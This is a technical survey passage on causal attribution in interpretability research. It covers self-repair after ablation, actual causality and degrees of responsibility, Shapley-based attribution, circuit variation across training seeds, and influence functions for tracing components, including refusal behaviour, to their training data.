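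Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for self-repair after ablating single attention heads, using a million tokens of ordinary training text for some of the models. They define self-repair as the change in the right token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. Many late heads showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes self-repair exceeded the head's original direct effect, so ablating the head raised the right token's logit.

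Some of this repair, possibly 30%, needs no other component at all. The final normalisation divides the residual stream by its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so everything left in it counts for more. If $S$ and $S'$ are the sizes before and after the ablation, $\ell$ is the original logit and $\Delta_{\text{direct}}$ is the change in the head's direct effect, then

$$\Delta \ell = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\ell + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta_{\text{direct}}.$$

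If the logit is 10, the lost direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02, the logit changes by $0.02 \times 10 - 1.02 \times 0.5 = -0.31$ rather than $-0.5$, so the 2% change in scale makes up for more than a third of the loss.

This part of the repair also depends on the replacement value. Rushing and Nanda examined the 2% of tokens on which one head in Pythia-160M had its largest direct effects. The ratio exceeded 1 on 91% of these tokens with resampled activations, 99% with the mean and 100% with zeros.

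The repair can also involve many components at once. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) zeroed ten heads in GPT-2 XL and found 0.97 logits of repair. Of this, 0.51 came from the combined response of MLP layers and heads other than the targeted heads and the copy-suppression heads, which lower the logit of a token the model is about to repeat. Some compensation also occurred in Pythia-410M when the heads were stored at low numerical precision instead of being removed, so it isn't limited to zero ablation.

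### Repair or constant opposition

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that much of what looks like repair after an ablation comes from interactions that were already present, rather than from a "backup" component that switches on when another fails. A component that constantly opposes another has less to oppose after an ablation, so the output partly recovers.

A single ablation can't tell these two explanations apart, so they varied the strength of the intervention. Let $a(x)$ be a component's activation on a prompt, and let $m$ be the midpoint between that value and its activation on a matched prompt with the opposite answer. Replacing the activation with $v$ then amounts to a dose of

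$$\lambda = \frac{v - m}{a(x) - m}.$$

The dose is 1 for the original activation, 0 for the midpoint, and −1 for the activation from the matched prompt.

Component $b$ in the earlier toy model shows why this scale is useful. Its value was 3 on English prompts and −1 on French ones, so the midpoint is 1. On an English prompt, zero ablation gives a dose of $(0 - 1)/(3 - 1) = -0.5$, which reverses the language signal and halves its size. On a French prompt, the dose is $(0 - 1)/(-1 - 1) = 0.5$, so half of the signal remains. Zero ablation is therefore a much stronger intervention on the English prompt than on the French one.

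Ahmad and colleagues applied such doses in four language models that had to judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. They changed these neurons and measured what later neurons and other fixed directions contributed. Between doses of 1 and −1, the contribution of a direction $r$ roughly followed a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda.$$

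Here $\text{own}_r$ is what $r$ contributes at the midpoint, and $\gamma_r$ is how strongly it depends on the main neurons. The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 directions, whereas a component that switched on only after a failure would produce a line that stayed flat and then bent. The slope was negative for 52 of the 68, which Ahmad and colleagues call counterweights. The weaker the main signal, the less these directions opposed it or the more they supported it. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the results at doses in between, with an $R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model.

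Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 directions because their weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so the share of counterweights among them is weak evidence about the rest of the network. But they also tested the IOI circuit, where seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

This doesn't quite contradict Gong and colleagues. They rank heads by how much the size of the effect grows, so a counterweight whose opposition only weakened would rank low, while one that came to support the right answer strongly could rank high. GPT-2 small may contain both dormant backups and counterweights. In either case, the total effect of the main heads understates their direct contribution.

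### What single ablations miss

Mueller treats backup heads and the Hydra effect as cases of preemption, and argues that methods that change one component at a time will systematically miss redundant causes. Mueller says these methods would find the main component but not its backup, but this is true only when the backup is incomplete. In the toy model with $x$ and $f$, they would find neither.

Compensation in real models is usually incomplete, so Heimersheim and Nanda expect the main component to remain visible. If compensation restores 70% of a large effect, the other 30% may still be easy to detect. The three name movers are a harder case, because ablating them all together removed only 11% of the logit difference.

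Mueller argues that overdetermination is a problem even though effects in neural networks are matters of degree, because researchers usually keep only components whose effect exceeds some threshold, which makes the answer yes-or-no again. Mueller adds that missing even a few components may matter, since models may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, in which case the missing components would not be a random sample.

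Mueller also concedes that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Parallel components usually add to one another, so each makes a measurable difference. The evidence for redundancy above likewise comes from components that respond to an ablation, not from components that were each sufficient from the start.

A separate difficulty is that counterfactual dependence isn't always transitive. In an example that Mueller borrows from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, but the hiker would have survived without the boulder. Similarly, a component can strongly affect a second component that strongly affects the output, yet have little effect on the output itself.

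Mueller found an example in Pythia-70M. An earlier circuit for continuing numbered lists contained a feature that promotes the next number, but nothing that fed into that feature. When Mueller changed the metric from the model's output to the feature's activation, the new circuit contained upstream features for individual numbers, then for sequences of numbers, then for increasing sequences. These features were missing from the earlier circuit because the researchers had measured only effects on the output.

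One of Mueller's remedies is to remove the components already found and search again, as Gong and colleagues later did. Another is to activate inactive components as well as ablate active ones. Testing every combination of components would solve the problem completely, but there are far too many to test.

### Actual causes

McGrath and colleagues ask whether responsibility for an effect lies with the layer that produces it in the intact network or with the layers that compensate when that layer is ablated. They suggest answering this with the theory of actual causality, which concerns the causes of particular events rather than general tendencies. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed the best-known definition of actual causality, which Halpern later modified.

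The definition applies to an outcome $\varphi$ that either occurs or doesn't, such as the right name having a higher logit than the wrong one. In the form given by Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026), in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, a set of variables $X$ with values $x$ is an actual cause of $\varphi$ if it meets three conditions:

- **AC1:** $X$ really had the values $x$, and $\varphi$ really occurred.
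- **AC2:** There are other values $x'$, and a possibly empty set $W$ of other variables, such that $\varphi$ would not occur if $X$ had the values $x'$ while $W$ kept its actual values.
- **AC3:** No smaller part of $X$ satisfies AC1 and AC2.

The set $W$ lets the definition handle preemption. Suppose a name mover promotes the right name enough for the model to output it while its backup is inactive, and that each of them can only be inactive or promote the right name. If we switch off the name mover, the backup takes over. But AC2 lets us hold the backup at its actual value, inactive, and then the model no longer outputs the right name. The name mover is therefore a cause. The backup isn't, because it was already inactive, and making it promote the right name would not stop the model from outputting that name.

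Gong and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind. After removing the main name movers, they held the heads their method selected at their outputs from the intact model, and the logit difference fell sharply. The name movers would be an actual cause of the right name's lead only if the difference fell to zero or below.

In overdetermination, by contrast, $A$ and $B$ are both active in the OR circuit. Neither is a cause alone, because if we switch one off, the other stays active whether or not we hold it fixed. The two together are a cause, and each is part of it. Halpern and Pearl's earlier definitions also allowed changes to the variables outside $X$. Under those definitions, $A$ would be a cause by itself, because the output depends on $A$ once we switch $B$ off.

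AC2 requires only that some alternative value $x'$ exists. This is a very weak condition for an activation, which can be any real number. A large enough value in almost any head could make the right name lose, so almost every head would be a cause or part of one. To get a useful answer, we have to limit the alternatives, but limiting them for one component can change the result for another whose own alternatives stay the same.

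*On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (Dyrkolbotn, 2017) gives an example in which the cause of a death depends on what one of two poisoners could have done instead. Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose and Julie gives him a full one. If Julie could have given nothing, her action alone is a cause of his death under the modified definition, and AC3 excludes Jane. If the least Julie could have given is half a dose, changing her action alone would not save Bob, so Jane and Julie are a cause together.

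The same can happen with two heads. Suppose head $A$ adds 0.5 and head $B$ adds 1 to a logit that must reach 1, and the replacement value for $A$ is 0. If the replacement value for $B$ is also 0, then $B$ alone is the cause. If it is 0.5, perhaps because that is $B$'s mean, $A$ becomes part of the cause although nothing about $A$ has changed. Dyrkolbotn considers this dependence a flaw in the definition. For neural networks, it is at least a reason to report the replacement values of all components, not only the one that receives credit.

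### Degrees of responsibility

A yes-or-no definition treats a decisive component and a nearly redundant one alike if both are causes. Hana Chockler and Halpern therefore defined a degree of responsibility. As Chockler, Kroening and Sun (2021), in *Compositional Explanations for Image Classifiers*, explain, it equals

$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

where $k$ is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on this cause. These other changes must not alter the outcome by themselves. Anything that isn't a cause has responsibility 0. The definition builds on the earlier version of actual causation, in which other variables can change.

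Voting is the usual example. Suppose a candidate wins 11–0. One voter could reverse the result only if five others switched sides first, making the vote 6–5. So $k = 5$ and each voter has responsibility 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, any one of the six could have reversed the result, so $k = 0$ and each has responsibility 1. The five who voted for the loser have responsibility 0 for the win.

We can replace the voters with heads. Suppose eleven heads can each add 1 to the logit difference, and the rest of the model lowers it by 5.5. The right name wins if at least six heads are active. On a prompt where all eleven are active, the logit difference is 5.5. Zeroing any one head doesn't change which name wins, and each head has responsibility 1/6. On a prompt where only six are active, the logit difference is 0.5 and each active head has responsibility 1.

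If the metric were the logit difference, zeroing an active head would lower it by 1 on both prompts. The redundancy appears only when the metric is which name has the higher logit. This supports Mueller's observation that additive components are individually detectable, but it also means that a metric with a threshold, such as accuracy or refusal, can fail to detect them.

Responsibility also depends on the replacement value. Suppose that patching from a counterfactual prompt changes a head's contribution from 1 to −1 instead of 0. On the prompt with eleven active heads, each patch lowers the logit difference by 2, so three patches are enough to reduce it from 5.5 to −0.5. Then $k = 2$, and each active head has responsibility 1/3 instead of 1/6.

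Bertossi (2026), in *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations*, points out that we also have to choose which variables can change. A variable we treat as fixed background can't be one of the $k$ changes. In our example, if six of the eleven heads had to stay active, the other five could never change the winner, so their responsibility would be 0.

### What is normal for an activation

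Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock proposed limiting the alternatives by ranking whole situations by how normal they are. An alternative counts as evidence of causation only if it is at least as normal as what actually happened. For example, a warehouse fire depends on both a dropped match and oxygen in the air. The match counts as the cause because a warehouse without a dropped match is normal and one without oxygen isn't. The ranking can also be used to grade causes instead of excluding some of them.

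In ordinary life, "normal" can mean what usually happens, what the rules require, or how a thing is supposed to work. Nobody specified what an attention head is supposed to output, so frequency is the most obvious standard for activations. A mean can fail this standard. In an example that Mueller takes from Neel Nanda, the activations of two neurons always lie on a circle, so their mean is the centre, which never occurs.

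Zero is a better baseline for some components than for others. Mueller considers zero ablation unprincipled in general, but makes an exception for units whose default value is zero. These include the features of sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Such a feature is usually inactive. The name movers have no such default on IOI prompts, where they usually copy a name.

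A larger problem is that Halpern and Hitchcock rank situations, not single values. A silent name mover may be normal, and so may a silent backup, but on an IOI prompt the two might never be silent together. Yet we needed that combination to show that the name mover is a cause. Li and Janson noted that almost every intervention on a network creates a combination that no input would produce, so a strict rule based on frequency would leave hardly any causes. It seems more workable to rank only the replacement values, for example by preferring an activation from a common type of prompt to one from a rare type, and to accept that the combination will be unusual.

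### Averaging over the other components

Some methods average a component's effect over many states of the other components rather than look for one decisive combination. Zhang and colleagues list two in their survey. Neuron Shapley, by Ghorbani and Zou (2020), applies Shapley values to a network's components. Component modelling, by Shah, Ilyas and Madry (2024), ablates random sets of components, fits a linear regression to predict the output from the set ablated, and uses each component's coefficient as its attribution.

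Both methods need a replacement value for the ablated components and a distribution over the sets to ablate. The Shapley formula fixes this distribution. It is equivalent to choosing how many of the other components to leave intact, with every number from none to all equally likely, and then choosing a random set of that size. In the regression, the researcher chooses the distribution. If each component is ablated independently with probability $p$, with enough samples a component's coefficient equals its average effect when each of the others is ablated with probability $p$.

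In the OR circuit, removing $A$ has an effect of 1 if $B$ is missing and 0 otherwise, so its average effect is the probability that $B$ is missing. In the AND circuit, its average effect is the probability that $B$ is present. In the last column of the table, the model gives the right name if at least six of eleven identical heads are intact, so removing one changes the answer only if exactly five of the other ten are intact.

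| State of the other components | Effect of $A$ in OR | Effect of $A$ in AND | Effect of one of eleven heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| All intact (single ablation) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Each missing with probability 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.0015 |
| Shapley weights | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| Each missing with probability 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The attribution to one head ranges from 0 to 0.25 across the rows, although the heads and the replacement value are the same in every row. Its degree of responsibility, 1/6, falls within that range. Shapley values have the advantage of adding up to the whole outcome. Each of the eleven heads gets 1/11, whereas their degrees of responsibility sum to 11/6. But Shapley values can't distinguish the OR circuit from the AND circuit, although the two respond in opposite ways when one component is removed.

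Albantakis, Marshall and colleagues (2017), in *What caused what?*, make a similar choice in a theory of actual causation for systems with discrete states. To isolate what one part of a system contributes, they average over all possible states of the other elements, weighting each state equally. But equal weights are also a reference distribution. If each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small could be either intact or ablated, nearly all of the weight would fall on states with 54 to 90 heads ablated, and a network damaged that badly may not perform the task at all.

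A small ablation probability is easier to defend for explaining the intact model, because most of the network still works as usual. But the table shows that highly redundant heads then get almost no credit. If the goal is to predict the effect of removing many components, for example to make the model smaller, the distribution should match the planned removals.

### What can be computed exactly

Finding the smallest set of changes is hard even for simple systems. Bertossi analyses a circuit with one AND gate and one OR gate that gives the wrong output, and finds that the OR gate has responsibility 1 for the fault and the AND gate has responsibility 0. With two gates we can check every case by hand, but in general computing responsibility is intractable even when every variable is binary.

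Strobel and colleagues have developed an exact method for finding causes under the modified definition. For each possible cause, they start with every choice of which other variables to hold fixed, and compute upper and lower bounds on the network's output across all these choices at once. If the bounds show that the prediction never changes, they discard these choices. If the bounds show that it always changes, they have found a cause. Otherwise they split the choices into two groups, according to whether one more variable is held fixed, and repeat the calculation on each group.

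This method found every minimal cause in models with up to 28 variables, within a limit of 180 seconds per case. Each variable can be part of the cause, be held fixed or follow its usual equation, so 28 variables give up to $3^{28}$, or about $2.3 \times 10^{13}$, combinations. With 30 variables, two-thirds of the cases finished in time. There was more than one minimal cause in 68.7% of cases, so a method that reports only one would often give an incomplete answer.

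The variables in these experiments are yes-or-no input features, such as whether a loan applicant has a high income, rather than components inside the network. Equations describe how these features influence one another. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small would have about $5 \times 10^{68}$ combinations, even with only one replacement value per head. The bounds let the method skip many combinations, so we can't calculate the exact running time from this count, but the count is far larger than anything Strobel and colleagues tested.

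For larger problems, researchers have to approximate responsibility. Chockler and colleagues divide an image into four regions, compute the responsibility of each by masking them in every combination, and then divide the regions that matter into smaller ones. They repeat this with many divisions and average the results, because a single division can be uninformative, as when an object in the centre of the image gives all four quarters the same responsibility. One could group attention heads similarly, but the method relies on important pixels usually being near other important pixels, and heads that do the same job can be in different layers.

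## Training runs and training data as the reference

The earlier sections mostly took the trained network as given. A claim that a head carries out a task can cover one network, every network trained with the same recipe from different seeds, or a whole family of models. A claim that certain training data produced the head compares the actual training run with one that used different data.

### One network or a population

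Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, defines a model instance as a particular architecture with particular initial weights, trained on a particular dataset. Researchers can only measure instances, but they usually hope to learn about models they haven't measured. Trott adds that the models available for study are not a representative sample, because research or commercial interests determined which ones exist.

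A claim about many networks needs a rule for finding the component in each of them. The number of a head within its layer is arbitrary, since exchanging two heads in the same layer doesn't change what the network computes. Suppose that every seed produces exactly one useful head in a layer of 12, with an effect of 3, and that its number is random. Averaged over seeds, head number 9 has an effect of 3/12 = 0.25, which is not the effect of any head in any of the networks. If $c(\theta_r)$ is the component that the rule picks out in the network with seed $r$ and weights $\theta_r$, the quantity of interest is instead

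$$\mathbb{E}_r\left[s(c(\theta_r), B; \theta_r)\right]$$

which is 3 in this example. The rule should not simply choose the head with the largest measured effect, because the largest of many noisy measurements will usually be above zero even if no head does the job.

Trott lists five ways in which components of two networks might correspond:

- Function: they do the same job, wherever they are.
- Position: they are in the same layer, or at the same relative depth.
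- Development: they appear at a similar point in training.
- Relations: they interact with other components in the same way.
- Configuration: they occupy a similar region of weight space or activation space.

In Trott's view, two circuits must at least share a function to count as the same, and the other four criteria can strengthen the case. Induction heads, which continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, meet these criteria well. Researchers have found them in models of various sizes, at similar relative depths and points in training, and they always work with another head that attends to the previous token.

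Trott tested development and position on a simpler component, the 1-back head, which attends from each token to the one before it. The score of head $h$ on a text of $n$ tokens is

$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A_h(i, i-1)$$

where $A_h(i,j)$ is the share of its attention that the head gives to token $j$ when processing token $i$. Trott computed this score at 16 points in training for nine seeds of each of four Pythia models, with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. All of them had trained on the same data, and the test sentences came from ten English stories.

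Strong 1-back attention appeared very consistently after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, which is less than 1% of the training data. A single curve fitted to predict each network's highest score from the training step alone explained 95% of the variation across all seeds and sizes. Larger models developed the heads slightly earlier, and their scores rose more steeply and peaked higher. The heads' position was less consistent. In the 14-million-parameter model, they tended to appear in either layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed, and position varied even more across the four sizes.

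These results support the claim that the Pythia recipe produces a 1-back head early in training, but not that it puts one in a particular layer. The average correlation between two networks' curves was 0.99 for networks of the same size and 0.95 for networks of different sizes, though any two curves that rise once at about the same step will be highly correlated. Trott also tried dividing each head's score by its attention to the current token, which changed the results for position but not for timing. Trott preferred the undivided score because it requires no assumption about the right baseline.

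The study covers only what the heads attend to. Trott did not intervene on them, so we don't know whether they have the same effect on predictions in every seed.

### Equal accuracy with different circuits

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, measured circuit size by intervening on the model. They used pairs of IOI prompts that differ only in the repeated name and so have different right answers. They ran the model on one prompt, replaced the outputs of a set of heads at the last token with those from the other prompt, and counted a success if the model now preferred the other prompt's answer. They defined circuit size as the number of heads in the smallest set that succeeds on more than 90% of pairs. This set is much smaller than Wang and colleagues' circuit of 26 heads, because the rest of the model keeps working normally.

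He et al. measured GPT-2 small and five models with the same architecture that differed from one another only in seed. For each model, they took the 14 heads with the largest individual effects and tested all 16,384 subsets on 2,048 pairs of prompts. They also tested every pair of the 144 heads.

| Model | Task accuracy | Success of best two heads | Success of best three | Size at 90% | Size at 95% |
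|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 99.6% | 46.6% | 90.5% | 3 | 4 |
| Seed 21 | 99.2% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 49 | 98.9% | 90.7% | 99.2% | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 81 | 99.7% | 97.5% | 99.9% | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 343 | 99.5% | 90.5% | 99.0% | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 777 | 99.8% | 95.6% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 |

(The size of 4 for GPT-2 small considers only the 14 selected heads.)

At the 90% threshold, GPT-2 small needs three heads and each of the other five models needs two, although all six solve the task almost perfectly. This difference may come from the training data or recipe rather than the seed, because OpenAI trained GPT-2 small, while Stanford's Mistral project trained the other five on an open dataset with its own recipe. At 95%, three of the five Mistral models need two heads and two need three, and the seed alone explains that split.

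The sizes also depend on the exact threshold. GPT-2 small's best three heads clear the 90% threshold by half a percentage point, and so does the best pair in seed 343. At a threshold of 91%, GPT-2 small would need four heads and two of the seed models would need three. The success rate of the best pair is more informative because it doesn't depend on the threshold. It is 46.6% in GPT-2 small and at least 90.5% in the others.

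In all five seed models, the best pair has one head in layer 8 and another in layer 9 or 10, but the head indices within those layers vary. The circuit size can also change during a single run. In one seed model, the size at the 95% threshold went from two to three and back to two over the second half of training, while accuracy stayed between 97.3% and 99.2%. A claim about that run therefore also has to specify the checkpoint.

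Five seeds are a small sample for a claim about a training recipe. Even if 45% of all seeds needed more than two heads at the 90% threshold, five randomly drawn seeds would all need only two about 5% of the time ($0.55^5 \approx 0.05$). He and colleagues trained 30 small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, to report whether the number of ones so far in a binary sequence was odd or even. Each network had six hidden units, and all 30 reached 100% accuracy. Ten needed two units to carry the answer, nineteen needed three and one needed four. The result for this recipe is naturally stated as a distribution, in which about 63% of networks need three units, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 44% to 80%.

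Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, point out that researchers who study something across seeds implicitly treat the details of each seed as noise. This is reasonable when asking what a training recipe tends to produce, but an engineer who wants to edit one deployed model needs those details.

Claims about a family of models have the same problem on a larger scale. He et al. found that recalling a country's capital takes exactly two heads in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model but exactly three in the 0.5- and 3-billion-parameter versions. In *The Explainability Illusion*, Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026) studied vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and represent each one as a token. Researchers often interpret these models by applying the final classifier to every patch, and many expect patches showing an elephant to score higher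 for "elephant" than the background.

In a standard model called ViT-B/16, the object scored higher than the background on 98.4% of images. In a model with the same architecture but trained with a different optimisation method, it did so on only 6.4%. The figure was at most 22.5% in every tested model that had learned to match images with captions, such as CLIP. Poor performance doesn't explain the reversal, because all the classifiers were accurate.

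Schaffer and colleagues proved that a toy transformer can implement the best possible rule for a simple task in infinitely many ways, some of which give the expected pattern and some the reverse. In their controlled experiments, the task and the data affected how likely a training run was to end with each pattern, but didn't determine the outcome. A claim that vision transformers represent objects at the objects' own positions is therefore a claim about particular trained models, or about how often a particular training recipe produces models that do this.

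### How far apart are two runs of the same recipe?

Companies usually fine-tune a finished model, and researchers often compare the network before and after to see what the fine-tuning changed. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) argue in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* that researchers also need to compare several runs of the same fine-tuning.

Researchers fine-tuned the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to call software functions and recorded which sparse autoencoder features were active together in two of its layers. For each network, they kept the 10,000 strongest pairs of features. The distance between two networks is the share of pairs that appear in only one of them, out of all the pairs that appear in either.

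They compared three methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on example answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it on pairs of a better and a worse answer. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model generates several answers to a prompt and learns from how their rewards compare. In the table, a run counts as "outside" if it is farther from the original model than any two reruns are from each other.

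| Fine-tuning | Distance between reruns | Distance from original model | Runs outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, 29 steps | 0.034–0.038 | 0.057–0.062 | 5 of 5 |
| SFT on Llama-3.1-8B | 0.022–0.026 | 0.044–0.045 | 4 of 4 |
| DPO, 12 steps | 0.030–0.033 | 0.032–0.034 | 3 of 4 |
| DPO, 29 steps | 0.030–0.033 | 0.032–0.036 | 1 of 4 |
| DPO, 60 steps | 0.029–0.033 | 0.032–0.037 | 3 of 4 |
| GRPO | 0.035–0.039 | 0.034–0.039 | 0 of 5 |

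Two SFT runs that differ only in their seed are more than half as far apart as either is from the original model. Much of the difference in a single before-and-after comparison is therefore specific to that run. Still, on both models, SFT clearly moves the network farther from the original than two SFT runs are from each other. DPO's change is at the edge of its run-to-run range, and GRPO's was indistinguishable from run-to-run variation in the study.

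The number of runs limits the strength of this evidence, however large the difference. Suppose fine-tuning changed the network no more than rerunning does, so the original model was like one more run. With $k$ reruns, each of the $k + 1$ networks would be equally likely to be the one that differs most from the rest. The chance that the original model lay outside the range of all the others could then be as high as $1/(k+1)$. Four reruns can therefore show at best $p \leq 0.2$, and $p \leq 0.05$ requires at least 19. Chen and colleagues later ran 20 SFT reruns, and all 20 fell outside.

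After 29 steps, all four SFT runs were farther from the original model than any of the four DPO runs. There are 70 ways to label four of the eight runs SFT and the other four DPO, and two of them separate the groups completely, one in each direction. The probability of complete separation by chance is therefore 2/70, or 1/35.

Fine-tuning may have changed the model even if the result falls inside the range. Suppose each run replaces 100 of the original pairs of features. If two runs share no replacements, they differ from each other in 200 pairs and from the original in 100, which is well inside the range. If they share 50 replacements, they differ from each other in 100 pairs, the same number as from the original. Up to half of the change could therefore be common to every run without putting any run outside the range. Chen and colleagues likewise treat the GRPO result only as a failure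 to detect a change, and note that their original model is the runs' common starting point rather than a random draw.

The measurement itself added noise. Building the same graph on another type of graphics processor changed it about as much as changing the seed did. An earlier version of the analysis, which mixed graphs from two types of processor, found 0, 2 and 4 DPO runs outside the range after 12, 29 and 60 steps. Chen and colleagues read this as an effect that grew with training, but withdrew that reading after building every graph on the same hardware.

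A trained network should be compared with its own starting point. In one model, the top 1% of features received 42.7% of the total connection weight before GRPO, and the concentration was the same afterwards. Without the original model for comparison, this concentration could look like a result of reinforcement learning.

Even the SFT result doesn't show that the model computes its answers differently. Chen and colleagues corrupted the features that had outgoing connections only in the SFT graph. This changed the SFT model's output 12 times as much, on average, as corrupting random features that were active about as often. But in the two valid tests, these features became less important relative to those specific to the original model's graph, whereas a new mechanism should have made them more important. Chen and colleagues therefore claim that SFT changed which features are active together,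 not that it built a new mechanism.

### What it means for data to produce a component

To say that some training data produced a component is to compare training with the data and training without it. Let $Z$ be the full training data, $G$ the part of interest, and $Z'$ the data after something else has taken the place of $G$. Let $\theta(Z, r)$ be the network that results from training on $Z$ with seed $r$, and let $m$ measure the component, for example by the highest 1-back score of any head. The effect of $G$ is

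$$\Delta(G) = \mathbb{E}_r\left[m(\theta(Z, r))\right] - \mathbb{E}_r\left[m(\theta(Z', r))\right].$$

This has the same form as the effect of a component, and it leaves similar choices open. The first is what to put in place of the removed documents. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 documents, of which 100 are computer code. Names are repeated in all 100 code documents and in 90 of the others. If the strength of a head is 0.005 times the number of documents with repeated names, training on the full dataset gives a strength of $0.005 \times 190 = 0.95$.

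| What replaces the code | Documents with repeated names | Strength of the head | Effect of the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Documents like the other 900 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Documents of which half repeat names | 140 | 0.70 | 0.25 |

Removing documents from the training data without replacing them resembles zero ablation, and it also shortens training. Replacing them with typical documents is more like resampling. If the head reached full strength after only 80 documents with repeated names, the effect would be zero in every row. Redundant training data can therefore go undetected in the same way as redundant components.

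The average over seeds matters when a component forms in some runs and not in others. Suppose a head forms in 60% of runs with the data and 40% without it, so $\Delta(G) = 0.2$. If we train one network each way and the outcomes are independent, there is a 36% chance that the head forms only with the data, a 16% chance that it forms only without it, and a 48% chance that the two runs agree. Using the same seed for both runs doesn't necessarily help, because changing the data also changes the batches that the network is trained on from then on.

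The third choice concerns the stage of training. Biderman and colleagues note that data seen later in training has a larger influence on the final model. One can reshuffle the data and retrain, which averages over the positions where $G$ might fall, or keep the run as it happened and measure how $G$ affected this model at the point where it appeared. They complain that researchers often confuse the two. The stage at which we measure the component also matters. In Trott's Pythia models, data that came long after the first 2 billion tokens can't explain why 1-back heads first appeared, but it may explain why they lasted.

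### Influence functions

Retraining a language model many times for every example would be far too expensive. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang (2017) applied to modern machine learning, estimate the result from the trained model alone. Suppose training finds the weights $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss over $n$ examples. Removing one example $z$ moves the minimum slightly, and a first-order approximation gives its effect on $m$ as

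$$m(\hat\theta) - m(\hat\theta_{-z}) \approx -\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla m(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z, \hat\theta).$$

Here $\hat\theta_{-z}$ is the minimum without $z$, $\nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$ is the gradient of the loss on $z$, and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. The gradient determines which way $z$ alone would move the weights, and $H^{-1}$ adjusts for how quickly the average loss rises as the weights move in each direction.

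For a model with a single weight and a loss of $(\theta - z)^2/2$, the best weight is the mean of the data. With the data 1, 2 and 6, the mean is 3, and removing the 6 lowers it to 1.5, so the true effect of the 6 is 1.5. The Hessian is 1 and the gradient is $3 - 6 = -3$, so the formula gives 1. The estimate is poor because the 6 is a third of the data. With 1,000 examples, the error would be 0.1%.

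Neural networks violate the assumptions behind the formula. Their loss has many minima, training usually stops before reaching one, and $H$ often has no inverse, so researchers add a small constant to its diagonal. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022), Bae and colleagues found that the resulting estimates often matched retraining poorly but closely matched another quantity, which they called the proximal Bregman response function. To compute it, one starts from the trained network and changes how much the loss on $z$ counts, with penalties that keep the network's weights and its outputs on the training data close to what they were.

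An influence score measures a well-defined effect, but only for a small change to one trained network. It doesn't measure what would happen with other seeds or in a run trained without the example $z$. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a head would not have formed without $z$.

TracIn uses the actual training run as its reference. At several checkpoints, it takes the inner product of the gradient of a training example's loss and the gradient of the behaviour, then adds up the results. Biderman and colleagues group TRAK, which compresses the gradients with random projections, with the methods that estimate the effects of reshuffling and retraining. Two methods with different references can rank the same examples differently without either being wrong.

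### From training examples to heads, features and refusals

If $m$ measures a component instead of a prediction, the same approach can trace the component to its training data. *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, by Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), does this for neurons, attention heads and sparse autoencoder features, with a separate test for each kind of component. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, by Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), extends it to behaviours whose circuits are unknown, such as refusing harmful requests.

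They first fitted a linear model that predicts how likely Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct is to begin its answer with "I can't", using 75 sparse autoencoder features from one layer. If $X$ holds the features' activations on a set of prompts and $Y$ the log-probabilities of refusal, the weights of the linear model are

$$W = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top Y$$

where $\lambda$ is a constant that keeps the weights small. They then took 200 fine-tuning examples, half of them refusals of harmful requests and half helpful answers to harmless ones. For each example, they trained the language model on it for a single step and estimated how $W$ would change. The change can come through $X$, if the model now represents the prompts differently, or through $Y$, if it has become more or less likely to refuse.

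The reference in this method is the existing model before one extra training step. The method shows the effect of training on an example next, which may differ from the example's effect in the middle of a full fine-tuning run. The linear model also only roughly approximates the language model. On a set of harmful prompts, it predicted refusals with 67.3% accuracy, compared with 62.6% for always guessing the more common outcome.

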